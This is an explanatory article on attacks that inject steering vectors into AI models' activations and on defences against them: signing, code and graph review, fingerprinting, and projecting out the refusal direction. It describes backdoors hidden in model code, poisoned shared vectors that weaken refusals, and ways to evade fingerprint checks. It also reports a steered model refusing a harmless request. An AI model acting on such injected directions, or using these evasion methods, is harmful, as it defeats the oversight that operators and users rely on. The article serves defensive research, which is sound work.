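# Defences against steering-vector and activation-injection attacks on multimodal and diffusion models

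## What a direction-injection attack is and how it reaches a deployed model

A direction-injection attack changes an AI model's behaviour by shifting the numbers the model computes internally as it processes an input. The attacker picks a direction in the space of those numbers that corresponds to a behaviour, such as refusing requests or praising a brand, and causes the model's internal state to move in that direction. The user's prompt may be innocent, and the trained weights may be unchanged from the developer's release. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on text-only chatbots, on vision-language models (which take images and text together and answer, rank or classify) and on diffusion models, which generate images by turning noise into a picture in steps, usually guided by a text encoder that converts the prompt into numbers. Defences range from inspecting files before loading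 them to retraining the model so that these shifts have less effect. Much of the evidence for these defences comes from text-only models.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. The numbers a layer computes for a given input are called activations, or hidden states. A small model may use a few hundred numbers per token, and a large one tens of thousands.

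Most current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer does not replace the list it receives. It computes a new list and adds it to the old one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream: at any depth it equals the token's starting numbers plus the output of every layer so far. Each layer makes two additions. An attention step brings in information from other tokens, and a small feed-forward network then works on each token by itself:

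x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

This helps an attacker because later layers receive only the total. If an attacker adds a vector between two layers, nothing in that total marks the vector as different from an earlier layer's output. Elhage and colleagues point out that information added to the stream persists until a later layer removes it. They also saw hints that a few components remove information by reading it and adding its negative, though apparently to manage the model's own data.

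The stream also has no privileged coordinates. If you rotated the whole space and adjusted the layers to match, the model would behave as before. A concept like refusal therefore need not sit in any single entry of the list, so a defender cannot simply watch one entry for it.

### How a steering vector is made and applied

A steering vector is a direction in activation space which, when added to the activations, pushes the model towards a behaviour or concept. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) described adding such vectors to a language model whose weights stay frozen. The simplest recipe subtracts the activations for one prompt from those for its opposite, "Love" and "Hate" for instance. According to *From Weights to Activations* (2026), an overview of the field, averaging over many examples of each kind gives a more robust vector. The vector v is then the average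 activation with the behaviour minus the average without it, and the model carries on from

h' = h + a·v

where h is the original activation and a sets the strength.

Suppose activations had only two numbers. Two prompts that ask for a formal tone give (6, 5) and (2, 7), which average to (4, 6). The same prompts without the request give (0, 4) and (2, 0), which average to (1, 2). The difference is v = (3, 4), a vector of length 5. If a new prompt gives h = (2, 1), the attack adds a times v to h. At a = 1 the model continues from (5, 5), near the formal examples. At a = 0.5 it continues from (3.5, 3), and at a = −1 from (−1, −3), on the far side of the informal examples. At a = 10 it would continue from (32, 41), which no ordinary prompt produces, and its output would probably be incoherent. *Trojan Activation Attack* (Wang and Shu, 2024) describes the same trade-off for an attacker, whose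 push makes the output less coherent if it is too strong and has no effect if it is too weak. A useful attack therefore has a minimum size, which gives a detector something to look for.

Defences use two further vector operations. The first, cosine similarity, measures how closely two vectors point the same way, from 1 for the same direction to 0 for perpendicular. For example, (3, 4) has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with (4, 3) and 0 with (4, −3). The second deletes a direction from an activation by measuring how far the activation extends along that direction and subtracting that much. The activation (2, 1) extends 2 units along v, so deleting v leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to v.

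The direction most studied for safety is the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless requests. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed it for 13 open text-only chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Adding it made the models refuse ordinary requests. One Gemma model, asked for three benefits of yoga, declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Deleting the direction made the models comply with many harmful requests they would otherwise have refused. The researchers call the direction necessary and sufficient for refusal, which is a little strong as a general claim because they picked it from many candidates, across layers and token positions, partly for how well it switched refusal on and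 off. The experiment shows that each model has one such direction, but not whether it has others.

### Where a shift can enter

In a vision-language model, an image encoder turns the picture into numbers. A fusion component maps those numbers into a form the text side can use, or mixes them with the text directly, and a stack of language layers produces the answer. A shift can enter at any of these stages. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) placed theirs in the language layers of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL, which answer questions about pictures, and in the text encoder of BLIP, which they used for image retrieval. They did not modify the image encoders. A malicious picture has to enter through the image encoder, and its effect appears at a later stage.

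Activations in these models depend on the image as well as the text. Briglia and colleagues warn that a direction estimated from text-only prompts may partly capture the absence of an image. This warning should apply equally to a defender who uses a refusal direction from text-only prompts as a reference in a vision-language model.

Image generators offer more places to inject a vector. FLUX.1, a recent diffusion model built from transformer blocks, passes the prompt to its denoiser (the part that removes the noise) through two channels, described in *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026). One text encoder supplies a vector for each token. Another supplies a single vector summarising the whole prompt, which adjusts the computation inside the blocks. The denoiser's early blocks keep text and image in separate residual streams that exchange information through attention, and its later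 blocks merge the two. *SHIFT* steers the summary vector and the text stream. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) instead adds a vector to the image stream at every block from number 18 onward, out of 57. Older generators use a convolutional denoiser called a U-Net, and *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024) reports steering inside the one in Stable Diffusion XL.

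All three of those works study control rather than attacks, so they show only that the denoiser responds to this kind of steering. Briglia and colleagues attacked only the text encoders of Stable Diffusion and FLUX, but there is little reason to think the denoiser would be harder to steer. Konovalova and colleagues ran the denoiser for 4 steps per picture in the fast version of FLUX.1 and 28 in the full version. They found that a single vector computed at the first step worked about as well as a separate vector for each step. Vectors computed on the fast version also worked on the full one.

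### Three routes, by what the attacker must control

An attacker has the most power when they control the model's code. A downloaded vision-language model often comes with more than weights. The package can include the definition of the architecture, and loading it may run the provider's own code. Briglia and colleagues hid a step in such code that adds a fixed vector when a trigger (an input feature that switches on hidden behaviour) appears in the prompt, and adds zero otherwise. A defender who has downloaded the package can inspect everything from the source files to the activations at run time. Ordinary benchmarks will not reveal the change, because without the trigger the model behaves like the original. Further training on the defender's own data does not remove the step, since it has no trainable parts. The defender can, however, read the code or run the weights in an implementation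 from a trusted source. A customer who rents the same model over the web can do neither, because they see only prompts and answers. Wang and Shu count web services among the places where an attacker might release a compromised model.

An attacker needs less control where people share steering vectors. The attacker can publish a vector, or the example texts from which users will compute one, and wait for somebody to use it. In *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited eight open-source steering libraries for text models. None used digital signatures or hash checks, so the libraries gave users no way to confirm that a file was the one its maker had published. All eight allowed a loaded vector of any size to alter activations at any layer, and none monitored the model at run time for signs of an abnormal addition. Four could execute code when loading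 a file, so a supposed vector could be a program, giving the attacker the same access as the code route. According to the paper, the platforms that host the files scan them and review their descriptions, but do not verify who uploaded a vector or test its effects on a model.

The defender on this route has one large advantage: the suspicious object is a short list of numbers, which anyone can compare with known harmful directions, edit, discard or recompute. Recomputing it gives limited protection, because the attacker may have tampered with the texts it is computed from. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) considers a careful user who recomputes the vector from the published, tampered texts and gets a perfect match, which confirms only that the arithmetic was correct.

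An attacker may also control only the input. In *VISOR*, Phute and Balakrishnan (2025) produced single images that affect the vision-language models LLaVA-1.5 and Idefics2 much as a steering vector would, across a range of prompts. They didn't need access to the running system, but they did need full access to a copy of each model beforehand, which is easy to get for models with public weights and much harder for others. Inspecting the model files won't reveal this attack because the attack doesn't change them. An operator that runs the model itself can alter images before they reach the encoder, monitor the activations for unusual changes, or retrain the model. A third party that only buys access can alter images and check the model's answers.

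### Prompt injection, weight poisoning and legitimate steering

Ordinary prompt injection puts instructions into text that the model will process, such as a web page or an email. It works through the meaning of the words, so a filter can look for readable instructions. Wang and Shu argue that such defences fail against activation attacks, which leave the prompt unaltered. This holds for both the code route and the vector route. An image that imitates a steering vector is an input, so a filter could in principle stop it, but the image need not contain any legible instructions.

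Weight poisoning changes the stored parameters, either through tampered training data or by direct editing. Direction injection can leave them all unchanged, in which case comparing them with the developer's originals won't detect it. However, Arditi and colleagues show that deleting a direction from the activations during a run is mathematically equivalent to a particular edit of the weights. The same change in behaviour can therefore be made in the code or in the parameters, and a defender who inspects only one of them can miss it.

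Legitimate steering is the hardest to tell apart from an attack because the arithmetic is identical. Operators like the technique because, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes, it usually needs less data than retraining, takes little compute to run and leaves the parameters unchanged. Konovalova and colleagues use it as a safety measure, subtracting a concept's vector to suppress that concept in the generated pictures. Adding the same vector brings the concept out. An addition is an attack when the person responsible for the model did not choose it or does not know what it does, and neither fact is visible in the numbers. A defence that blocks every addition would also block the operator's own.

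### How to read the numbers

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker's intended behaviour appears. Percentages from different papers are rarely comparable because the intended behaviour varies so much. Arditi and colleagues count an attempt as successful when the model answers a harmful request instead of refusing it, while one experiment by Briglia and colleagues counts refusals of harmless requests. Yan and colleagues, who study hidden advertising, count the share of neutral consumer questions to which the model replies with the target brand. Their rates are hard to interpret without a baseline from the untouched model. On a small text-only Llama model, the attack had a success rate of 95.6% for Nike and 73.3% for Mercedes, but the untouched model already mentioned Nike in 57.8% of its answers and Mercedes in 4.4%. The attack therefore raised the rate by 37.8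 percentage points for Nike and 68.9 for Mercedes.

The corresponding figure for detectors is the false-positive rate, the share of clean inputs wrongly flagged. Even a low rate can cause serious problems at scale. For example, a service might receive a million clean requests and a hundred malicious ones a day. A detector that catches 90% of the attacks and has a 1% false-positive rate would raise 90 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real.

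Both figures depend on whether the attacker knows about the defence. An adaptive attacker does, and designs the attack around it, so a result against an attacker who doesn't is best read as an upper limit on the protection the defence gives. Some defences fail even against attackers who don't know about them. For example, a check that rejects unusually long vectors would have failed in seven of the eight cases in Aidakhmetov and colleagues' experiments on two text-only models, because the poisoned vectors were essentially the same length as legitimate ones.

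### Two proposals from 2023

In *Trojan Activation Attack*, first circulated in 2023, Wang and Shu showed that added vectors could make two families of text-only chat models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, less truthful and less likely to refuse. They suggested two countermeasures in a short paragraph but tested neither.

One proposed defence is a model checker, which would confirm before deployment that a model is clean and has no additional files, since an attacker who adds a vector must store it somewhere. This check is too narrow. Looking for additional files would miss the attack by Briglia and colleagues, which is inside a required file, the model definition. It would also miss a malicious image, which arrives only after the check. An additional file doesn't prove an attack either, since a user who steers a model on purpose has one by choice. A better checker would examine where each component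 came from and what its code does. For a shared vector, it would examine which directions the vector contains and whether the harmful part can be removed before use.

The other idea is to build the defence into the model, so that a vector added from outside disrupts the residual stream and the attack visibly fails, producing gibberish. This could in principle cover all three routes, because it does not depend on how the vector got in. But every transformer layer works by adding to the stream, so the model would have to distinguish a foreign addition from thousands of its own. An operator also could not deliberately steer a model that breaks whenever a vector is added.

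Later run-time defences mostly require less. An external activation monitor reads the model's activations and raises an alert when they look wrong. Some researchers train the model itself to report steering or to behave normally despite it. Counter-steering shifts activations away from a harmful direction while the model runs. Concept erasure, a further defence for image generators, changes the generator so that it no longer produces a chosen kind of content in response to either a prompt or an injected vector.

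## Checking where a model and its code came from

Before running a downloaded model, a defender can check its integrity (whether the files are the ones the publisher released) and its safety (whether the files do anything harmful). A model can have one without the other. If a mirror site corrects a typing error in a configuration file, its copy loses integrity but remains safe. If the publisher of a vision-language model includes a hidden steering step, exact copies of the release have integrity but are unsafe. Digital signatures, the standard tool for these checks, establish only integrity.

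### How model signing works

Signing starts from a hash, a short number of fixed length computed from a file's contents. Changing one bit of the file gives a different hash, and for modern hash functions nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. As *Sentry* (2025) explains, the publisher signs the hash instead of the whole file. Signing takes a private key that only the publisher holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

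A model is usually a directory of files, so the publisher needs to sign all of them together. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the main standard for this, from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The signing program writes a manifest listing each file with its hash, then signs the manifest. A user recomputes the hashes, compares them with the list and checks the signature. The manifest can cover weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets. It could also cover the code that defines the architecture, since the format treats a model as a collection of files.

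A valid signature identifies the signer, but the user must still decide whether that is the right signer. Sigstore, an open-source signing system that OMS supports, lets publishers sign with an online account instead of managing a key. Sigstore's *The Importance of Verification* warns that users must know beforehand who the signer should be. If a stranger signs an altered copy of Qwen3-VL, the signature will still verify as the stranger's. According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, a valid signature also does not guarantee that the account was free of intruders or that the signed file is "good".

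Several large publishers now sign their models. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs its Granite models, though its *Signature verification* calls the feature experimental. Signature checking has lagged behind. In OpenSSF's *Signing the Future*, a July 2026 podcast, Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI working group, said that loading frameworks such as PyTorch might later verify signatures automatically. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) similarly found that enforcement at download is still manual, so a signature gives no protection unless the user checks it.

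### Files the signature does not cover

Many publishers sign only part of a release. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) evaluated a common arrangement in which the signature covers the weights or a packaged program, but templates and wrapper code remain editable. An attacker can change those files without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole bundle, and verifying it when the model runs, prevents this attack by design. By the same reasoning, a signature would miss steering logic inserted by a third party unless it covered the model definition as well as the weights.

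Even a full manifest covers only the files in the directory. Models also need framework libraries and drivers to run, and *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that current checks cover the model but not this environment. An attacker who alters one of those libraries can change the activations of a correctly signed model.

A further gap comes from quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, often 4 instead of 16, so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Someone other than the developer usually does the conversion, so the user runs a file that the developer never signed. The converter can sign the new file, but that signature does not prove that the converter made it from the developer's weights without tampering.

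A user could check where a converted model came from by repeating the conversion and comparing the results byte for byte. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories on the Hugging Face model hub that use GGUF, a popular format for running models locally. Of the 198 that contained model weights, none recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion. All 198 omitted the build environment (the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings), partly because GGUF has no field for it.

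For four repositories of Qwen models, Liu and Tsai supplied two details that the publisher had omitted, a compiler setting and the exact recipe for each part of the model. They could still reproduce 7 of 8 files exactly on one type of processor and 5 of 8 on another. They also tried a statistical test to separate tampering from harmless rounding differences, but random changes to as many as 0.2% of the weights could pass as rounding, and a targeted edit also passed. They therefore rely on exact reproduction. This check would expose a converter who added a vector, but not a vector already in the source weights, because an honest conversion would preserve it.

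### Steering logic that stays dormant

Briglia and colleagues' study of July 2026 concerns an attacker who acts before any of these checks begin. The attacker is the publisher, or somebody able to alter the package before release. They do not touch the training data and never see the customer's prompts or systems. The hidden step is an ordinary steering addition with a switch:

h' = h + T(x)·s

where s is the steering vector and T(x) is 1 if the trigger appears in the prompt x and 0 otherwise.

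The defender in this threat model runs standard benchmarks and gives the repository an ordinary inspection. For a benchmark question without the trigger, h' equals h exactly, so even a longer benchmark is no help unless it happens to contain the trigger. Briglia and colleagues found clean accuracy unchanged in their visual question-answering tests. With the trigger present, Qwen3-VL refused every harmless question in two test sets, and LLaVA-1.5 refused 98.7% in one and 99.8% in the other. In another test, both models answered "no" every time when asked whether a harmful image was harmful. (The scoring counted any reply beginning with "No", so a general push towards that word would also have scored 100%.)

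How well the logic stays hidden depends on the trigger. The refusal experiments used the word "image", which appears in many ordinary questions about pictures, so a careful tester might activate the logic by accident. A rare character would be much safer for the attacker. A defender could in principle test every token in a 100,000-token vocabulary, which is a manageable number of runs, but if the trigger is a pair of tokens, there are 10 billion combinations.

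Defences that clean the weights do not help much either. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) introduced this class of attack for image-recognition networks in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* and showed that it can survive retraining from scratch. Fine-pruning, an older defence, deletes neurons that are rarely active on clean data. Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025) judge fine-pruning poorly suited to these attacks in their survey, *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, because the harmful logic may be an extra branch of the architecture rather than a set of neurons.

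### The code-review experiment

The logic is visible in the code, so Briglia and colleagues tested whether people could find it. They recruited 14 machine-learning practitioners (one master's student, ten PhD students and three people from industry). Each received four model-definition files, one clean and one altered for both Qwen3-VL and BLIP, the image-retrieval model. The alterations affected about 1 to 1.5% of each altered file and followed the style of the surrounding code.

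In the first phase, the participants had 15 minutes to read the files, choose the version they preferred in each pair and explain why. Nobody had told them about a possible backdoor. Eight preferred the altered Qwen3-VL file and six the clean one, while ten preferred the altered BLIP file and four the clean one. They cited coding style, the arrangement of imports, apparent modularity and what looked like added features, and no one raised a security concern.

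The researchers then warned the 14 participants that a backdoor might be present, described in general terms how it would behave, and gave them five more minutes. One participant found the mechanism in the Qwen3-VL file, and nobody found the one in BLIP. Several marked harmless components as suspicious.

Briglia and colleagues treat their results as qualitative evidence because the sample is too small for broad statistical conclusions and preferences between code files are subjective. If all 14 participants had chosen by tossing a coin, ten or more would have picked the altered BLIP file about 9% of the time, so the experiment shows only that the alteration did not put people off, not that they preferred it. One detection in 14 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from well under 1% to about a third.

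Another limit the researchers give is that participants saw only the relevant files, whereas a real auditor would first have to find them among a repository's other code and its dependencies. This should make real detection harder. But five minutes is very little time for four files, and a paid auditor would take longer. The result is evidence against relying on a quick read by a competent colleague, which is probably the best check most downloaded models get, but it is weaker evidence about a thorough audit.

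### Refusing the publisher's code

A simpler precaution is not to run the publisher's code. In Hugging Face's transformers library, which many developers use to load models, the trust_remote_code setting determines whether code from the model's repository may run. If a user leaves it off and the library has its own implementation of the architecture, the library uses that implementation to run the weights. A steering vector stored among the weights would then have no effect, because the library's code contains no step that adds it.

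Leaving this setting off should defeat the attack on Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-1.5 when it arrives through a model repository, because the library includes both architectures. Briglia and colleagues did not test this defence. Some legitimate models, including Microsoft's Phi-3.5-vision-instruct and Salesforce's codet5p-16b, need the setting switched on, so users get used to enabling it. The setting also doesn't block code installed as an ordinary software package. A developer could install altered model definitions with a supposedly faster version of Qwen3-VL, or a project could pull in such a package as a dependency that nobody chose directly.

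### Comparing the computation graph

A reviewer with a trusted original can look for differences from it instead of having to recognise malicious code. The reviewer can compare the source files or the computation graphs, which map every operation a model performs and how results pass between operations. Comparing graphs has the advantage that renaming variables or rearranging the code does not change them.

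The steering logic in Briglia and colleagues' study should change the model's graph in a way that is easy to describe. In a normal language model, the tokens themselves feed only into the bottom of the stack. In the altered model, they also feed into a middle-layer gate that controls an addition to the residual stream. Comparing the two graphs would show an extra branch and an extra addition.

Checking a model's computational graph for tampering goes back at least to *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020), which proposed it for a different attack. In that attack, the attacker alters the code that computes a model's training error, and the extra computation changes the graph. The defender publishes a signed reference graph and requires an exact match at every training step, since an attack can succeed even if it is active in only some steps. The researchers built a prototype and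 noted that an attacker could evade the check by finding a way to update the model without changing the graph.

Childress and colleagues recommend a similar comparison for finished models. A developer keeps an accurate specification of the intended architecture, exports the model in a standard format such as ONNX, and looks for unexpected gates, shortcuts from input to output, or unfamiliar operations. The recommendation comes without a measured detection rate for added steering logic. Requiring an exact match would also reject many legitimate models, because software that speeds up a model often merges or replaces operations. The defender has to decide which differences are harmless, and the code-review experiment suggests that people do this badly without help.

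Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, need no reference because they prove a property of the graph itself. Servers often process several users' requests together in a batch, and they showed that added logic can let one user's request steer the answer given to another. They tested two text-only models, Gemma-2B and Apertus-8B, and the vision-language model Qwen2-VL-2B. When steered at their most vulnerable layers, the models refused in all 100 attempts. The untouched models refused 0%, 11% and 29% of the time respectively.

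Their checker tracks whose data could have influenced each value in the model by labelling it with the lowest and highest user numbers involved. A value computed from user 2's request has the label (2, 2). Combining it with a fixed weight doesn't change the label, but combining it with a value from user 5 changes it to (2, 5). Later operations can never narrow this range. If an output meant for user 2 has any label other than (2, 2), the checker reports a possible leak.

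Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 model files from Hugging Face. It proved 361 free of leaks between users and found leaks in 269, all caused by one operation used in quantization rather than by an attack. The paper reports neither result for the other 1,050. The checker could assess only files that used batches, had fixed sizes throughout and contained only operations it had a rule for. Even the most complex models took less than 30 minutes to check. A proof holds only for the input sizes checked, so an operator has to repeat the analysis for every size it plans to serve.

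Of the defences here, the checker comes closest to a code-level defence designed for added steering logic, but the researchers did not measure how often it catches their attack. They argue that detection follows from the design. This argument is convincing for steering between users, as long as the software that turns the graph into a running program can be trusted. However, the checker proves a narrow property and would pass the model in Briglia and colleagues' study, because the logic there reads a user's own prompt and adds a fixed vector, which leaves every label at (2, 2).

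### Checking what a host runs

Customers who rent a model over the web have no files or graph to inspect. Signatures on stored files don't cover what the host's computers produce, as Sharif notes in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. If the model's weights are public, the host can record some of its activations, and a verifier with its own copy of the model can process the same text and compare its activations with the host's.

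Complete activations are too bulky to send, so researchers compress them into fingerprints. *TOPLOC* (2025) keeps only the largest values and their positions, encoded as a polynomial, and needs less than a thousandth of the storage. *DiFR* (2025) multiplies the activation vector a by a random matrix P with far fewer rows than a has entries:

f = P·a

The verifier computes its own f' in the same way and measures the distance between f and f'. Different hardware rounds numbers slightly differently, so a small distance is normal, but a large one suggests that the host ran something else. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), this version can match the accuracy of earlier methods with as few as two tokens and send 25 to 75% less data. These methods are for language models, and there appears to be no published test of any of them against an added steering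 vector.

In principle, a vector added partway through the model would change the later activations and therefore the fingerprint. A dishonest host can evade this check by generating the answer with the steered model, running the finished text through the clean model and submitting the fingerprints from that second run. They will match because they record how the clean model processes the text, not which model wrote it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* describes this weakness for *TOPLOC* and a related method. *DiFR* also states that its activation check cannot confirm that the host chose the words honestly.

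*DiFR* argues that a host substituting a cheaper model to save money would gain nothing by also computing the correct fingerprints, because that would cost as much as running the correct model. This is a good argument for hosts trying to save money, but an attacker who wants to insert advertising or suppress refusals may be willing to pay for both runs. Catching that attacker requires a second check on whether the clean model would plausibly have produced the answer. One method compares a set of the host's answers with answers from a trusted copy of the model but, like a benchmark, it can miss steering that depends on a trigger absent from the test prompts.

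### When the publisher is the attacker

Suppose a company releases its own version of Qwen3-VL with dormant steering logic in the model definition. It lists every file in the manifest and signs with its real identity. Verification succeeds because these are the files the company released. Liu and Tsai likewise note that a converter's signature is just as valid on a file with a backdoor. Reproducing a quantized copy also gives a perfect match, as do activation fingerprints if the verifier uses the company's package as the reference.

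SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry framework for securing how software is built, states that its controls cannot directly protect against a malicious producer. Users need another basis for trust, and SLSA suggests, as one option, an open repository with many active users, who are more likely to notice bad code. The code-review experiment gives reason to doubt that this works for steering logic, at least if those users only read the files.

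The signature does give the victim evidence, because a tampered model either fails verification or can be traced to whoever signed it, as Google (2023) argued in a post on model signing. The risk of being traced may deter a company with a reputation to lose, but it is unlikely to deter someone using a new account. In either case, the evidence is useful only after somebody has discovered the harm.

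Only checks whose reference comes from someone other than the publisher still work. Refusing the company's code works here because the library has an independent implementation of Qwen3-VL. Comparing the graph with the original developer's would also reveal the extra branch. Neither check is possible if the company invented the architecture, because it then supplies the only implementation and the only reference graph.

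Arditi and colleagues showed that deleting a direction from a model's activations is equivalent to editing its weights, so the company could also leave the code alone and put a shift into the weights. The code and the graph would then match the trusted originals. But this edit has no trigger and acts on every prompt, so ordinary tests of the model's behaviour might detect it.

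## Cleaning a steering vector before it is used

A shared steering vector can pass every check of its origin and still weaken a model's refusals. Its publisher may have planted this effect or may not know about it. In either case, the user can edit the vector before adding it to the model. The simplest edit subtracts the part of the vector that points away from refusal. On two text-only models, this removed most of the harm from deliberately poisoned vectors, but it has been much less effective on vectors whose harmful side effects were unintended.

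### How a poisoned vector passes inspection

Recomputing a shared steering vector from its example texts does not reveal whether somebody tampered with those texts, and other routine checks can miss the tampering too. Aidakhmetov and colleagues studied an attacker who publishes the texts, the vector, a recommended strength, and a certificate that the vector follows from the texts. The advertised purpose is harmless, such as making a model answer in Spanish. The careful user in their threat model recomputes the vector, reads the texts, and tries the vector on ordinary prompts, then installs it if nothing looks wrong.

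A poisoned bundle can pass all of these checks. The texts look normal because the attacker replaced only about 6% of the replaceable words, mostly with near-synonyms ("concise" for "short"). The vector also still works as advertised. In six of the eight test cases, the share of answers with the advertised attribute stayed within 7 percentage points of the clean vector's share, and in the other two it was 8 and 11 points higher.

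An AI reviewer did little better. Claude Sonnet 4.5, told to flag harmful or tampered entries, flagged all 128 openly harmful prompts in a control set but only 17 of 960 poisoned texts. Eleven of the 17 came from one sentence about explaining a refrigerator to a ten-year-old, where an odd substitution happened to suggest a danger to children. The harm is in the average difference between the two groups of texts, which a reviewer cannot see by reading them one at a time.

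People already share vectors in this way. According to Aidakhmetov and colleagues, llama.cpp, a program that runs models locally, can apply a downloaded vector with one command-line option, and Hugging Face hosts ready-made vectors for several open models. They say the practice is still small compared with sharing whole models.

### Harm without an attacker

Steering vectors made for harmless purposes can also weaken a model's refusals. *Steering Externalities* (2026) measured their effect on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round those refusals. One automated jailbreak on a text-only model succeeded 20% of the time without steering, 26% when the model was steered to answer in JSON, and 34% when it was steered to be more compliant.

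Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) audited six text-only chat models of 3 to 32 billion parameters in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They used vectors for behaviours with no explicit tie to refusal, such as self-awareness, openness and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Steering usually changed the attack success rate on plain harmful requests by less than 15 percentage points. When combined with two simple jailbreak templates, it often raised the rate by more than 30 points, and by 57 in the worst case. Some vectors instead lowered the rate by as much as 50 points.

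A vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction predicted its effect on jailbreaks better than the meaning of the behaviour it steered towards. Steering towards sycophancy made jailbreaks more successful, as expected, but steering towards coordination with other AI systems made them less successful. In five of the six models, the correlation between similarity and effect on attack success was between −0.92 and −0.95, so vectors closer to the refusal direction protected the model more. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, showed no such relationship.

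### Subtracting the anti-refusal component

Let r be the anti-refusal direction, which is the refusal direction reversed and scaled to length 1. Adding r makes a model refuse less. A defender can estimate r from harmful and harmless prompts, at the layer where the steering vector will be added.

The defender wants to subtract just enough of r from the vector v that nothing remains along r. If c is the amount to subtract, then

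(v − c·r)·r = 0

v·r − c(r·r) = 0

Since r has length 1, r·r equals 1 and c equals v·r. The cleaned vector is therefore

v_clean = v − (v·r)r

If v = (0.4, 0.9) and r = (1, 0), then v·r is 0.4 and the length of v is √(0.16 + 0.81), about 0.985, so their cosine similarity is 0.4/0.985, about 0.41. Subtracting 0.4r from v leaves (0, 0.9), whose cosine similarity with r is 0. If the second component carries the advertised attribute, the subtraction leaves that attribute unchanged.

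Cleaning shortens the vector slightly, from 0.985 to 0.9. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.59 to r would lose about 19% of its length. Some methods scale the cleaned vector back up, which also strengthens whatever is left in it.

Arditi and colleagues used the same arithmetic to delete the refusal direction from a model's activations, but here the defender applies it once, to the steering vector alone. The model's activations keep their refusal component, so the model can still refuse.

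### Results on poisoned vectors

Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested the projection on two text-only models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using four attributes on each: answering in Spanish, in French, in lowercase, and with bold text. The clean vectors were almost perpendicular to r, with cosine similarities no larger than 0.10. The average similarities for the poisoned vectors ranged from 0.22 to 0.59. These averages are high, given that two random directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional space usually have a cosine similarity within about 0.03 of zero.

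With a poisoned vector, the models complied with 20 to 55% of 100 harmful requests, 19 to 51 percentage points more than with the clean vector. Projecting out r lowered the compliance rate by 27 points on average and closed about 82% of the gap between the poisoned and clean vectors. In three of the eight cases, the rate fell to or below the clean level. The share of answers with the advertised attribute changed by at most 9 points.

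Cleaning a vector that was already clean made little difference. In seven cases it changed attack success by no more than 5 points and the advertised attribute by no more than 2. The exception was Gemma's lowercase vector, which produced lowercase answers only 14% of the time even before cleaning. For attributes like these, a user could therefore clean every downloaded vector without first deciding whether to trust it.

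The 82% figure probably overstates how well the defence works, however. The attacker pushed the vector towards one particular estimate of r, and the paper reports no test in which the defender estimated r separately, using other prompts. A real defender would remove a direction slightly different from the one the attacker aimed at.

Aidakhmetov and colleagues ran the adaptive test on a related defence, a screen that rejects any vector whose cosine similarity with r exceeds a cap. They used their strongest case, the lowercase vector for Llama, where poisoning had raised attack success from about 4% to 55%. The attacker knew the cap and kept the vector's similarity below it. At a cap of 0.10, attack success was 5.7%, so the attacker recovered about 3% of that increase. Across caps from 0.05 to 0.30, the attacker never recovered more than 9% of it.

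This is good evidence that an attacker cannot do much with a small amount of r, at least in this one case. It is weaker evidence about the projection, because the attacker in the test still aimed at r and accepted less of it. An attacker who expected the defender to project out r would look for another change to the vector that also lowers refusal, and the experiment did not test this.

Aidakhmetov and colleagues also draw the simpler lesson that users should test a vector on harmful requests before installing it. Their careful user tested it only on the kind of prompt it was advertised for. Testing on harmful requests doesn't require an estimate of r, but it can miss a weakness that appears only under a jailbreak.

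### Why ordinary vectors are harder to clean

Li and colleagues applied the same subtraction to their unpoisoned behaviour vectors. They measured how much steering raised or lowered attack success, averaged over behaviours and steering strengths. Removing the refusal direction reduced this average change by only 11 to 25%, depending on the model. For Qwen2.5-14B under one jailbreak template, it fell from 20.6 points to 17.4.

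Li and Kasneci (2026) later found much the same in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*. They steered three text-only models towards corrigibility (accepting correction), power-seeking and self-awareness, and measured attack success on plain harmful requests and under six jailbreaks. They then compared removing the refusal direction with removing a direction learned separately for each vector. The table gives their averages.

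| Text-only model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
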